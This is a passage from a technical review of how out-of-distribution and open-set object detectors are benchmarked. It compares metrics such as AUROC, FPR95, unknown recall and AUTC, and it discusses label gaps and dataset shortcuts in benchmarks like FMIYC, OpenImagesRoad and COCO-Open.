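Lee and colleagues' second check contradicts the idea that VOS had been recognising the dataset all along. When they took the ID objects from COCO, VOS's AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, whereas it fell by 13.1 in Caldarella and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments differ in more than the source of the ID images. Lee and colleagues kept the benchmark's OOD images and used only correctly labelled ID detections. Caldarella and colleagues built a new set of unknown objects from COCO and used a different version of Faster R-CNN. Something in that new setup must have lowered VOS's AUROC, but it probably wasn't the image source alone. VOS's lead therefore looks fragile, but the evidence that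 it depends on a dataset shortcut is much weaker than for SAFE.

### Known objects in the OOD images

The benchmark also assumes that OOD images contain no ID objects, but Montoya and colleagues had to remove many pictures of people and dining tables. Part of the problem seems to be that OpenImages has labels such as "human nose", "human beard" and "houseplant", which a search for "person" or "potted plant" would miss. The overlap with BDD100K's classes is smaller. Removing the images with people reduced the COCO set from 1,880 images to 1,873 and the OpenImages set from 1,761 to 1,695.

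*Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a detector that recognises over 500 OpenImages categories to search for such errors automatically. The detector found 220 ID objects in 104 of the 1,852 OpenImages pictures. Only 5.6% of the images were affected, but the ID objects made up 12.75% of the detections for the PASCAL-VOC model and 13.77% for the BDD100K model. Including these images raised FPR95 by 9.85 points for the PASCAL-VOC model and 5.58 points for the BDD100K model.

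Image classification has had worse cases. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each of the most popular OOD datasets for ImageNet and found ID objects in more than half of the images from each of two, Places and Species.

These errors make a good method look worse. Suppose a share $p$ of the detections on OOD images are really ID objects, and the method accepts 95% of them, as it does with other ID objects. Then

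$$\text{FPR95}_{\text{reported}} = (1-p)\,\text{FPR95}_{\text{true}} + 0.95\,p.$$

With $p = 12.75\%$, a method with a true FPR95 of 10% appears to have 20.8%, while one with 60% appears to have 64.5%. The better method's FPR95 rises more, so the gap shrinks, but the methods' order stays the same.

The order of the methods can change if one of them recognises the dataset instead of the objects. Such a method will flag a real bottle as unknown because the picture comes from OpenImages, and the benchmark counts this as a success. With the same $p$, even a method that judged every object perfectly would have an FPR95 of about 12% and an AUROC of about 94%. With Deformable DETR, PASCAL-VOC and OpenImages, SAFE beats both limits, with an FPR95 of 7.3% and an AUROC of 97.5%. The limits are only rough, because He and colleagues measured $p$ on YOLO detectors and it will differ for other detectors.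 Still, SAFE's scores fit with the background check, where it did so well on boxes without an object.

The opposite error, unknown objects in the ID images, also makes a method's results worse. He et al. estimate that 8.7% of PASCAL-VOC test images and 16.5% of BDD100K test images contain at least one unknown object. If the detector boxes a camel in one of these images, a good method gives it a low OOD score, so the camel counts towards the 5% of ID detections allowed below the threshold. The threshold then has to be lower, and more unknown objects in the OOD images pass as known.

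He and colleagues report a similar effect from unusual ID objects, such as birds with rare shapes or colours, and recommend testing each method with and without them. Testing without them helps explain why a method fails, but unusual ID objects will also appear when a detector is deployed.

### A test with both kinds of object in the same picture

SAM3-O2D2, the method of Görnhardt and colleagues, checks each of the detector's labels with SAM3, a large model that finds objects from a text description. If the detector has labelled an elephant as a cow, the method gives SAM3 the word "cow". If SAM3 finds a cow with a high enough confidence score, and it overlaps the detector's box at an IoU of at least 0.2, the method treats the detection as known. Otherwise, the method flags it.

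The main comparison is with RONIN, a method introduced in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). RONIN uses an image generator to repaint the contents of the box as the predicted class, then measures how much the result resembles the original. A cow repainted as a cow should still look much the same, while an elephant repainted as a cow should not.

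Görnhardt and colleagues tested both methods on the full COCO validation set, using Deformable DETR trained on PASCAL-VOC. Known and unknown objects often appear in the same image, so neither the dataset nor the scene determines whether an object is known. They matched each detection to a labelled object at an IoU above 0.3. A detection counted as ID if the object had the predicted class, and as OOD if the object's class was not an ID class. They ignored all other detections.

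The table compares this mixed test with the standard one, using PASCAL-VOC as ID data and COCO as OOD data. It includes a version of SAM3-O2D2 that ignores location, so a cow anywhere in the image is enough to confirm the label.

| Method | AUROC, standard | FPR95, standard | AUROC, mixed | FPR95, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RONIN | 92.31% | 25.36% | 81.72% | 51.21% |
| SAM3-O2D2, location ignored | 98.14% | 5.20% | 92.15% | 20.63% |
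| SAM3-O2D2, IoU of at least 0.2 | 97.52% | 6.56% | 94.11% | 16.19% |

On the standard test, SAM3-O2D2 did slightly better when it ignored where the object was. This makes sense because if an OOD image contains no cow, a method only needs to detect whether there is a cow somewhere in the picture. On the mixed test, the version that checks the location did better, so the standard test would lead a developer to choose the wrong version.

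All three scores are worse on the mixed test, but the mixing may not explain all of RONIN's fall. The standard results use only a few hundred images from each dataset. When Görnhardt and colleagues used all the images, with BDD100K as ID data and COCO as OOD data, RONIN's AUROC fell from 92.90% to 78.41%, while SAM3-O2D2's hardly changed. RONIN may have done unusually well on the smaller set.

RONIN also struggles with small objects, which its overall AUROC doesn't show. On the standard test, its AUROC was 94.7% for large objects but 51.1% for small ones, about the same as guessing. SAM3-O2D2's AUROC fell too, but only from 98.3% to 90.8%.

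Matching boxes to labels also fixes a problem with the ID side of the standard test, which counts every rejected ID detection as a false alarm, even when the method was right to reject it. The threshold was set so that SAM3-O2D2 rejected 5% of ID detections. Görnhardt and colleagues found that 4.73 of those five percentage points were the detector's own mistakes, such as a wrong class or a box with nothing in it. Only the other 0.27 points were correctly detected objects.

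The mixed test still leaves out boxes that match no labelled object, so a method could flag hundreds of patches of grass without affecting its score. It also leaves out unknown objects that the detector doesn't box. An FPR95 of 16.19% means that SAM3-O2D2 flagged about 84% of the detections that matched an unknown object. If the detector had boxed 20% of the unknown objects, roughly the share YOLOv8 boxed on COCO-Mix at a confidence threshold of 0.05, the system would have found about 17% of all the unknown objects.

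## Is unknown recall itself a sound yardstick?

Unknown recall measures what most users want to know, but it also depends on which objects people labelled, how many boxes the detector may output, how closely a box must fit and where the OOD threshold is set. AUROC and FPR95 avoid some of these problems. Unknown recall's weaknesses can greatly change a comparison between two detectors, but they probably explain only a small part of why it correlates only moderately with AUROC and FPR95.

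### The case for AUROC and FPR95

Montoya and colleagues brought the open-set metrics into this benchmark, but they also want to keep AUROC and FPR95, partly because these take less annotation work. AUROC and FPR95 require only images without ID objects, with no boxes around unknown objects. Checking a photo for 20 classes takes much less work than drawing a box around everything else in it.

A method also scores better on AUROC and FPR95 when it flags wrong detections that match no labelled object. Such detections matter because they could make a car brake for a truck that isn't there. On the farther OpenImages pictures, nearly every RT-DETR detection was wrong, and the Mahalanobis score flagged about 99% of them, for an FPR95 of 1.1%. Its unknown precision was only 12.4% because that metric counts most of these correct warnings as errors.

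This fits the role Montoya and colleagues give an OOD method, which is to monitor the detector's own output. If an engineer adds a monitor to check the labels on reported boxes, it makes sense to score only those boxes, and AUROC and FPR95 are sound measures of how well the monitor works.

### Objects that nobody labelled

COCO has labels for 80 classes, but its photos contain many other objects. Suppose a detector boxes a street lamp and the OOD method flags it as unknown. Because the lamp has no label, the detection doesn't raise unknown recall, and it counts as a false positive, which lowers unknown precision.

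Missing labels affect the two metrics differently. Suppose that a share $\ell$ of the unknown objects have labels, and that the system finds labelled and unlabelled objects equally often. Then

$$R_U^{\text{measured}} = R_U^{\text{true}}, \qquad P_U^{\text{measured}} = \ell \, P_U^{\text{true}}.$$

For example, suppose there are 20 unknown objects, and ten of them have labels. The system raises ten flags, and eight of them are on real unknown objects, four labelled and four unlabelled. Measured recall is 4 out of 10, the same proportion as the true recall of 8 out of 20. Measured precision is 40%, half the true precision of 80%.

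In *NEST*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason papers on open-world detection report recall but not precision for unknown objects. However, the assumption behind the first equation is doubtful. Annotators tend to label whole, familiar objects, and detectors probably find those more easily too. If so, measured recall is higher than recall over everything in the picture.

An extreme case comes from M-OWODB, a common open-world benchmark that introduces COCO's 80 classes over four tasks. In Task 1, the detector knows the 20 PASCAL-VOC classes and the other 60 are unknown. By Task 4 it knows all 80, so no labelled unknown objects remain. *DualMem* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted the boxes that three detectors labelled "unknown". In Task 4, none of these boxes could count as correct, and 49% to 71% counted as background. Some of the background boxes may well have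 been on real objects outside COCO's classes, but we can't tell how many from the labels.

### What counts as an unknown object?

More labelling would help only if people agreed on what to label. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani, 2022) argues that the task of finding all unknown objects is ill-posed. An open-set image classifier only has to decide whether an image's class is known. A detector must first decide which parts of the image are objects, and nobody can specify this in advance for every possible class. For instance, the paper asks whether a car's tires are objects, and the answer depends on the application.

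FMIYC has the same problem. Its near categories for OpenImages include clothing, food and knives, so failing to flag a jacket as unknown can lower a detector's recall.

Hosoya and colleagues propose naming a super-class, such as animals, and counting only unknown objects that belong to it. Annotators can then label every relevant object, which makes precision and average precision meaningful. An app that recognises animals should flag a species missing from its training data but can ignore an unfamiliar mug. Similarly, a driver-assistance system trained on one region's traffic signs should flag unfamiliar signs in other regions.

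They built four such tests and compared three published methods with two simple baselines. The baselines are ordinary detectors that flag a box as unknown when its highest class score isn't much larger than the second highest. The table gives the average precision for unknown objects, averaged over several splits of the classes.

| Method | Animals | Vehicles | Bird species | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
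| ORE | 15.6% | 0.3% | 19.8% | 0.4% |
| VOS | 6.1% | 6.9% | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| OpenDet | 33.0% | 14.4% | 27.0% | 9.9% |
| Faster R-CNN baseline | 34.2% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 3.0% |
| FCOS baseline | 41.8% | 18.7% | 24.7% | 4.4% |

VOS clearly beats older scores in AUROC on its own benchmark, but it did worse than both baselines on all four tests. The comparison may be partly unfair to VOS, because average precision requires a score that ranks the flags by confidence. VOS doesn't provide one, so the team used its energy value.

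A super-class makes the evaluation cleaner but narrower. BDD100K has no animal classes, so a moose on the road would count only if someone had thought to add animals to the list. A car needs an OOD method largely because of the objects that nobody thought of.

Ammar and colleagues reduce this problem by allowing several super-classes at once. Their OpenImagesRoad benchmark has 228,153 road images with 50 known and 113 unknown classes. Within each super-class, the more common classes are known and the rarer ones unknown. They used corrected labels because the original OpenImages labels sometimes mark one object twice, e.g. as a skyscraper and a tower. They also removed object parts, including clothing.

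They also separate two meanings of "unknown". An unseen object belongs to a class that never appears in the training images. An unlabelled object belongs to a class that appears there without labels, as many COCO classes do in PASCAL-VOC. This matters for methods that learn from promising unlabelled regions, because those regions may contain the classes used in the test. One such method, OW-DETR++, found 56.1% of the unknown objects on purely OOD images from COCO, compared with 33.4% for OpenDet. On OpenImagesRoad, where the unknown classes are unseen, the gap was smaller, with OW-DETR++ finding 84.7% and OpenDet 82.3%. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the training images may not explain all of the change.

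### Raising recall by drawing more boxes

Extra boxes never lower unknown recall. Zhang and colleagues point out that a detector could cover the image with a dense grid of boxes, label them all "unknown" and find almost every unknown object.

The number of boxes this takes is surprisingly small. Consider a square object and a box of the same size that is off by a fraction $d$ of its width, both horizontally and vertically. The two share $(1-d)^2$ of their area, so

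$$\text{IoU} = \frac{(1-d)^2}{2-(1-d)^2}.$$

This is at least 0.5 when $d$ is at most about 0.18. A 25 by 25 grid of boxes (625 in total) is therefore sure to hit an object a tenth as wide as a square image, wherever it is. For an object half as wide as the image, nine boxes are enough. Other sizes and shapes need their own grids, but a few thousand boxes would cover many of them.

Some real detectors can keep that many boxes. According to Zhang and colleagues, the public code of CROWD, an open-world detector from 2025, can keep up to 10,000 per image. They left CROWD out of their comparison for this reason.

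#### A cap on the number of boxes

In *Knowing the Unknown*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allow at most 100 boxes per image after duplicate removal. They reran CROWD under this limit and compared it with their own detector, IPOW, which describes objects by attributes that known classes share, such as wheels or four legs. On the first three tasks of M-OWODB, IPOW found 50.1%, 41.9% and 46.3% of the unknown objects, while CROWD found 42.9%, 31.4% and 34.7%. The comparison includes only CROWD's results under the limit, so it doesn't show how many more unknown objects CROWD had found with the extra boxes.

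A cap of 100 boxes per image prevents the worst inflation of unknown recall but is still generous. COCO-OoD, the set of images without known objects, has about 3.3 unknown objects per image. A detector that found all of them using all 100 boxes would have an unknown precision of about 3.3%.

The cap also makes recall depend on how the detector ranks its boxes. Zhang and colleagues traced 15,704 unknown objects through one version of their detector on M-OWODB. The detector put a well-fitting box labelled "unknown" on about 62% of them, but its recall was only 0.52% because higher-scoring background boxes filled the 100 places. Reversing the ranking of the same boxes raised recall to 37.6%. With a component trained to predict how well each box fits an object, recall reached 43.5%.

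#### An equal number of unknown boxes

Two detectors with the same cap may output very different numbers of unknown boxes. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared their detector, NEST, with two competitors at an equal number of unknown boxes. They counted each competitor's unknown boxes over the whole test set and kept that many of NEST's highest-ranked unknown boxes. The tasks in the table come from their own benchmark, which introduces the COCO classes in random order.

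| Competitor and task | Unknown boxes per image | Competitor's recall | NEST, same number of boxes | NEST, usual cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandBox, Task 1 | 5.1 | 10.5% | 12.2% | 42.5% |
| RandBox, Task 2 | 7.9 | 9.7% | 12.4% | 33.1% |
| RandBox, Task 3 | 8.7 | 12.8% | 18.4% | 40.9% |
| OrthogonalDet, Task 1 | 12.1 | 14.4% | 20.7% | 42.5% |
| OrthogonalDet, Task 2 | 20.8 | 13.2% | 21.0% | 33.1% |
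| OrthogonalDet, Task 3 | 53.1 | 22.8% | 37.2% | 40.9% |

NEST stays ahead in every row, so it does choose better boxes. But in Task 1 its lead over RandBox shrinks from 32 points to less than two. According to the paper, only part of the gain comes from using more boxes. That is true of the table as a whole, but it understates the effect of the extra boxes in Task 1. RandBox might not have gained as much from extra boxes, so a curve of recall against the number of boxes would be fairer to both.

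#### Counting the false boxes

Xiao and colleagues count false boxes directly, as the number of "unknown" boxes per image whose IoU with every labelled object is below 0.3. In Task 1 of M-OWODB, fewer than 10% of the "unknown" boxes from the three detectors matched a labelled unknown object. For PROB, one of the three, 9.1% matched, 46.3% were on background and 23.9% were on known objects.

They then built DualMem, a filter that compares the contents of each unknown box with stored examples of unknown objects and of background, and removes the box if it looks more like background. The table gives the results before and after filtering.

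| Detector | False boxes per image | Unknown recall | Correct unknown boxes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROB | 7.35 → 3.04 | 21.8% → 20.6% | 6.4% |
| OW-DETR | 2.83 → 1.56 | 2.0% → 1.8% | 7.5% |
| HypOW | 5.23 → 1.76 | 17.9% → 14.5% | 22.6% |

Judged by recall alone, the filter makes all three detectors worse, but most users would probably accept losing 1.2 points of recall on PROB to remove more than half the false boxes. The count of false boxes is also not enough by itself, since OW-DETR has the fewest before filtering and finds almost no unknown objects. The count also treats boxes on unlabelled objects as false. DualMem requires labelled examples of the unknown classes, which nobody has for truly unexpected objects.

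### Precision and average precision

Unlike recall, unknown precision and average precision penalise false flags. Ammar and colleagues' results on OpenImagesRoad show how much difference this makes. The OOD columns cover images with only unknown objects, and the other columns cover the full test set.

| Detector | Unknown recall, OOD images | Average precision, OOD images | Unknown recall, all images | Average precision, all images |
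|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDet | 82.3% | 45.4% | 71.5% | 9.3% |
| OW-DETR++ | 84.7% | 9.0% | 74.5% | 3.1% |
| OW-DETR+ | 81.6% | 4.5% | 69.3% | 0.7% |
| RandBox | 60.0% | 26.0% | 49.0% | 3.1% |

On the OOD images, OW-DETR++ has slightly higher recall than OpenDet but only a fifth of OpenDet's average precision. RandBox finds far fewer unknown objects than OW-DETR+, yet its average precision is nearly six times as high.

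Average precision is also flawed, because a detector that boxes every unknown object perfectly but gives each one a known label scores zero, the same as a detector that boxes nothing. Ammar and colleagues therefore add a version that ignores the labels and checks only the boxes. On the OOD images, OW-DETR++ scores 56.4% on this version and OpenDet scores 32.5%. Another version accepts a known label from the right super-class, so calling a helicopter an airplane counts as correct. OW-DETR++ leads on this version too, with 37.9% against 11.7%.

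OpenDet's average precision falls from 45.4% to 9.3% when the test includes images with known objects. One likely reason is that some known objects are wrongly flagged as unknown, which can't happen on purely OOD images. FMIYC measures precision only on OOD images, which inflates its values in the same way. With BDD100K as ID data, the standard Faster R-CNN makes 206,339 detections on the ID test images, and the usual threshold flags about 10,300 of them as unknown. It makes only 1,312 detections on the OpenImages pictures. Even if all of those were correctly flagged unknown objects, the combined precision would be about 11%. The exact figure depends on the mix of images, but on a real road, where most objects are known, false alarms could easily outnumber correct flags.

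Unknown precision is also unstable when a method flags very few boxes, because a handful of boxes then determines the result. Six results in FMIYC have an unknown precision of 100%, with an unknown recall between 0.1% and 0.3%. Another 23 have a precision of 0% and a recall that rounds to zero. On Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL-VOC, the Mahalanobis score flagged almost nothing on either the near or the far OpenImages pictures, but its precision was 100% on the near ones and 0% on the far ones.

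### The IoU cut-off and the OOD threshold

A box that is centred on an unknown object but 50% too wide and 50% too tall has an IoU of $1/1.5^2 \approx 0.44$. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the object counts as missed and the box counts as a false positive. This lowers both recall and precision, even though the box would still be a useful warning in a driver-assistance system.

Such boxes are common. Xiao and colleagues classed 20.8% of PROB's unknown boxes in Task 1 as ambiguous, more than twice the share that counted as correct. Most of these ambiguous boxes had a best IoU with a labelled object between 0.3 and 0.5. Some of them overlapped known objects, but a looser cut-off would probably still raise unknown recall noticeably. Hosoya and colleagues were stricter, averaging over cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95, so their figures aren't comparable with results at 0.5.

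Unknown recall also depends on the OOD threshold $\tau$, since it is measured at only one value. The usual rule gives every method the same 5% false-alarm rate on ID detections. Using the same rate is fair, but the choice of 5% is a convention. GEN with RT-DETR found no unknown objects on the near COCO images at 5%, but it might have found quite a few at 10%.

The confidence threshold can also change rankings. Hosoya and colleagues plotted the number of unknown objects that pass as known against this threshold for several detectors, and the order of the detectors changed as the threshold varied. nOSE is this count divided by the number of unknown objects, so its rankings must also depend on the threshold.

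Differences in protocol can reverse published rankings. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, PROB found 19.4% of the unknown objects in Task 1 of M-OWODB and HypOW found 23.5%. Xiao and colleagues used COCO's validation images and their own matching rules for nominally the same task, and measured 21.8% for PROB and 17.9% for HypOW.

### Could noise in unknown recall explain the moderate correlation?

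Random errors in a measurement pull its correlation with anything else toward zero. If $\rho$ is the share of the variation in measured unknown recall that is real, then

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho},$$

provided that the errors are unrelated to AUROC and FPR95. We can use this to check how much noise it would take to hide a strong correlation in FMIYC. For the true correlation with AUROC to be 0.9 instead of the recalculated 0.62, $\rho$ would have to be $(0.62/0.9)^2 \approx 0.47$. More than half of the variation in unknown recall would then be noise. For FPR95, the share would be about 41%.

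Chance explains very little of the variation in unknown recall. With 1,000 labelled unknown objects, a recall of 6% has a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points. The standard deviation across FMIYC's results is about seven points, so chance accounts for roughly 1% of the variance. Even if it accounted for ten times as much, correcting for it would raise the correlation with AUROC only to about 0.66.

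Comparisons within a single detector and set of images suggest a similar limit. Their median rank correlation between FPR95 and unknown recall was 0.92. Since a measured correlation can't exceed $\sqrt{\rho}$, at least 85% of the variation in those comparisons should be real. If the pooled data were no noisier, the true pooled correlations would be at most about 0.67 for AUROC and 0.75 for FPR95 in absolute value. These bounds are rough because they mix rank correlations with ordinary ones.

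It also misses errors that affect all methods equally on the same images, and incomplete labels mostly cause errors of this kind. If annotators labelled the COCO images more thoroughly than the OpenImages images, recall could shift for a whole split without changing the order of the methods within it. Montoya and colleagues acknowledge that their images contain unlabelled unknown objects but don't estimate how many, so the size of this effect isn't known. It would have to be very large to matter as much as coverage, which ranges from about 4% to 50% across FMIYC. Noise in unknown recall has probably lowered the published correlations by less than 0.1.

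## What should a benchmark for unknown objects report?

A benchmark should report AUROC or FPR95 to show how well the OOD score separates detections, and coverage to show how many unknown objects the detector boxes. It should also report unknown recall, nOSE and unknown precision, which measure what the score and the detector achieve together. If a table has room for only one of AUROC and FPR95, it should be FPR95, because it followed unknown recall more closely in FMIYC. The thresholds, the test images and the choice of detectors matter as much as the metrics.

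### Which numbers

Suppose a team tests two detectors, each with an old and a new OOD score, on images that contain 1,000 labelled unknown objects and no known ones. Detector A draws 250 boxes, and 200 of them each fit a different unknown object. Detector B draws 700 boxes, and 400 of them each fit a different unknown object. At the usual threshold, the old score flags half of the boxes as unknown and the new score flags 80%. These rates are the same for boxes that fit an object and boxes that don't. All the numbers in this example are invented.

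| System | FPR95 | Coverage | Unknown recall | nOSE | Unknown precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A, old score | 50% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Detector A, new score | 20% | 20% | 16% | 4% | 80% |
| Detector B, old score | 50% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 57% |
| Detector B, new score | 20% | 40% | 32% | 8% | 57% |

FPR95 shows that the new score is better but doesn't distinguish the detectors. Unknown recall improves with both changes, but the rise from 10% to 32% alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Including coverage in the table makes this easy to work out. Detector B doubles recall because it boxes twice as many unknown objects, and the new score multiplies recall by 1.6 because it flags 80% of the boxed unknown objects instead of 50%.

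The other two columns show the better detector's drawbacks. With the old score, switching to detector B doubles the share of unknown objects that pass as a known class, and more of its flags are on background. A team that can't tolerate false flags might prefer detector A with the new score, even though it finds half as many unknown objects as the best system.

A benchmark that measures unknown recall can also report coverage from the same labelled boxes. Montoya and colleagues already publish the two numbers that add up to coverage. Unknown precision needs more complete labels. A benchmark without them could still report it, but mainly to compare systems on the same images.

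It would also help to publish how many unknown objects the system flagged, how many it passed as known, how many it ignored, and how many of its flags were wrong. Readers could then calculate all four open-set metrics and their margins of error.

A benchmark should count each unknown object only once. *Beyond Known Objects* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2026) lists 1,296 misclassified unknown objects for the detector OW-DETR on a test set with only 433 labelled unknown objects, so the count must include several boxes per object. Dividing it by 433 would give an nOSE of about 300%, which could not be added to unknown recall to give coverage.

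### Which threshold

The choice of OOD threshold $\tau$ can change unknown recall a lot, as VOS's results on COCO-OoD showed, so a benchmark has to report how $\tau$ was chosen. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) recommends choosing it on ID data or on a separate set of OOD images, then using the same value for every OOD test set. A deployed system can't adjust its threshold to each new kind of unknown object.

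The simplest option is the usual 95% rule, applied to held-out ID images. The actual share that passes on the ID test images may differ from 95%, so the benchmark should report that share too. It should handle the confidence threshold $t^*$ the same way.

Researchers can also set a threshold with imitation OOD data. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, blacked out the labelled objects in ordinary validation images and treated the results as unfamiliar. They used these images to set a threshold for rejecting whole images. With Faster R-CNN, this threshold scored 87.7% on their balanced measure of correct decisions, compared with 83.2% for the 95% rule. The method needs no real unknown objects, but a photo with black rectangles is a rather poor imitation of one with a real unknown object, such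 as a moose in a street.

A benchmark that reports FPR95 needs to define it, because some papers treat ID examples as the positive class and others treat OOD examples as positive, which gives two different metrics. For one simulated model, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues calculated 46.3% using the share of known examples flagged when the model catches 95% of the unknown ones, and 80.1% using the VOS benchmark's definition.

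#### The Area Under the Threshold Curve

Measuring performance at a single threshold gives incomplete information. AUROC doesn't require a threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that this ignores how far apart the scores are. If every known image scores 0.49 and every unknown one 0.51, AUROC is 100%, but a tiny shift in the scores after deployment could ruin the result.

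They propose the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC) as an additional metric. It uses scores $s$ between 0 and 1 that are high for unknown examples, the reverse of the convention for $S$. For each threshold $t$, let $A(t)$ be the share of known examples that the method wrongly flags and $M(t)$ the share of unknown examples that it misses. AUTC is the average of the areas under these two curves:

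$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 A(t)\,dt + \int_0^1 M(t)\,dt\right).$$

Lower is better, with 0 for perfect separation and 0.5 for random scores. The formula has a simpler form, which the paper doesn't give. The area under $A$ is the mean score of the known examples, and the area under $M$ is one minus the mean score of the unknown examples. So

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\bar{s}_{\text{unknown}} - \bar{s}_{\text{known}})}{2}.$$

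AUTC therefore penalises a small gap between the two average scores. Three of the paper's simulated models have an AUROC of 100%, but their AUTCs are 5.2%, 29.5% and 42.7%. The model with the lowest AUTC gives known examples an average score of about 0.01 and unknown ones about 0.91, so almost any threshold would separate them.

AUTC has a weakness, which is that it depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose all known examples score 0.5 and all unknown ones score 0.9. AUTC is then 30%. Squaring every score changes them to 0.25 and 0.81 and lowers AUTC to 22%, although the method can separate the same examples as before. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. The sensitivity is a serious problem for a benchmark like FMIYC, because energy scores and Mahalanobis distances don't naturally lie between 0 and 1, and the choice of rescaling could decide which method ranks higher.

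A method can also have a better AUTC than another method but miss more unknown examples at the usual threshold. In a test of two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with Tiny ImageNet pictures as the unknown images, SNGP had a better AUTC than ODIN (26.4% against 33.6%). But at a 5% false-alarm rate, SNGP missed 14.1% of the unknown images, while ODIN missed 4.3%.

For detectors, AUTC, like AUROC, averages only over the boxes a detector produces, so it leaves out unknown objects that got no box. It may be worth reporting when a team expects scores to drift after deployment, although Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave open whether a larger gap between scores makes a method more robust. Reporting unknown recall at several false-alarm rates, such as 1%, 5% and 10%, would be more useful. This would show how much recall depends on the threshold, and the scale of the scores would not affect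 the result.

### Which images

The choice of test images determines which metrics a benchmark can report and how much labelling it needs. These four designs make different compromises.

| Benchmark | Test images | Labels required | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMIYC | OOD images without known objects, beside separate ID images | Boxes on unknown objects, and a check for known ones | Precision leaves out false flags on known objects |
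| OpenImagesRoad | Known only, unknown only, and all images | Boxes on known and unknown objects, and a class hierarchy | Ignores objects outside the chosen super-classes |
| COCO-Open | 890 images, many with both kinds of object | Boxes on all known and unknown objects | Small |
| Self-Aware Object Detection | 45,000 ID images, corrupted copies of them, and 110,000 OOD images | Boxes on known objects, and a check of the OOD images | Doesn't measure whether the detector finds unknown objects |

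AUROC, FPR95 and unknown recall are easiest to measure together on images without known objects, but in real use, known and unknown objects usually appear in the same scene. Images with both kinds of object show how often a system flags a known object as unknown, and they make it harder for a method to score well by recognising the dataset. They also take more work, because someone has to label both kinds of object and the benchmark has to match each detection to a label before calculating AUROC.

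#### OpenImagesRoad

Ammar and colleagues have separate test sets for images with only known objects and images with only unknown objects, as well as the full set. They don't report AUROC or FPR95, but the first two sets would be enough to calculate both. The unknown-only images would also give coverage, unknown recall and nOSE, and the full set would give a more realistic unknown precision. So this benchmark could provide every recommended metric without new labels.

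The benchmark also keeps its unknown classes out of the training images. The detector may still have seen them in earlier pre-training, however.

The definition of an unknown object is sometimes odd because it depends on how common a class is. CEA's page for the benchmark lists taxis and traffic lights as known, but ambulances and stop signs as unknown. People, trees, houses and cars are also known, so the images that contain only unknown objects must be rather unusual road pictures. If AUROC compares these with ordinary streets, a method could still score well by recognising the scene. Calculating AUROC on the mixed images as well would be safer.

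#### COCO-Mixed and COCO-Open

COCO-Open is a relabelled version of COCO-Mixed, which is called COCO-Mix in earlier comparisons. Zhang, Lu and Betz treat all 80 COCO classes as known, which leaves 433 labelled unknown objects in COCO-Mixed. They removed a few ambiguous images and labelled many of the unlabelled objects, such as traffic cones, raising the total to 1,853. A second person checked the labels.

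They tested the same detectors on both versions, which shows directly how missing labels affect unknown recall. The recall figures in the table are averages over IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95, so they are lower than they would be at 0.5 alone.

| Detector | Unknown recall, COCO-Mixed | Unknown recall, COCO-Open | Known-class mAP, COCO-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 17.8% | 13.5% | 45.7% |
| CAT | 15.9% | 9.6% | 49.9% |
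| PROB | 46.9% | 37.6% | 48.4% |
| HypOW | 48.7% | 37.5% | 48.6% |
| NAN-SPOT | 48.1% | 39.2% | 49.3% |

Recall fell by between 4 and 11 points for every detector. The objects that the original annotators left out must have been harder to find on average, so recall measured on the incomplete labels was too high. HypOW also dropped from first place to third, but its lead on COCO-Mixed was only 0.6 points. With 433 objects, a recall near 48% has a standard error of roughly 2.4 percentage points, so that lead was weak evidence that HypOW was better.

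More complete labels are worth having, but a benchmark with only 890 images should also report confidence intervals. A practical compromise would be to measure recall on a large set with ordinary labels and precision on a smaller, thoroughly labelled set.

#### Rejecting the whole image

Oksuz and colleagues avoid the question of which unknown objects to label. They argue that no one can clearly separate unknown objects from background at the box level unless every pixel of the training data has a label. In their Self-Aware Object Detection task, the system instead accepts or rejects the whole image. It should accept familiar images, including mildly and moderately corrupted ones, and reject images with no known objects. It may accept or reject severely corrupted images.

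Their baseline averages the uncertainty of the three most confident detections and rejects the image if the average is too high. On the general-purpose test, it separated ID from OOD images with an AUROC of 94.1% to 94.8% across four detectors. AUROC varied a lot with the kind of image. For Faster R-CNN, it was 99.8% on pictures of house numbers but only 83.7% on everyday scenes from Objects365, which probably look more like the training data.

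The design works well for a system that can hand a strange scene to a person. It also allows a much larger test, since nobody has to draw boxes around unknown objects. But because the OOD images contain no known objects, it doesn't test cases like a familiar street with one unfamiliar object. If the detector is confident about three cars, the baseline will probably accept the image even if it also contains a moose.

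Its main score, Detection Awareness Quality, is the harmonic mean of scores for decisions to accept or reject images, detection quality on ID images, and detection quality on corrupted images. Deformable DETR had the highest result on the general-purpose test, but it reached only 43.5% despite an image-level AUROC of 94.4%. The result was low mostly because of poor detections. The model scored 88.9% for its decisions, but 41.7% for detections on ID images and 29.6% for detections on corrupted images.

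A single overall score can also hide the result someone needs. On the driving test, Faster R-CNN was better than another detector, ATSS, at deciding which images to reject (91.0% against 85.8%), but ATSS had the better overall score. The component scores are more useful than the total, though some of them also leave things out. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) points out that missed objects don't affect the calibration error used in this task. Another component penalises missed known objects, but none counts missed unknown ones.

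### Which comparisons

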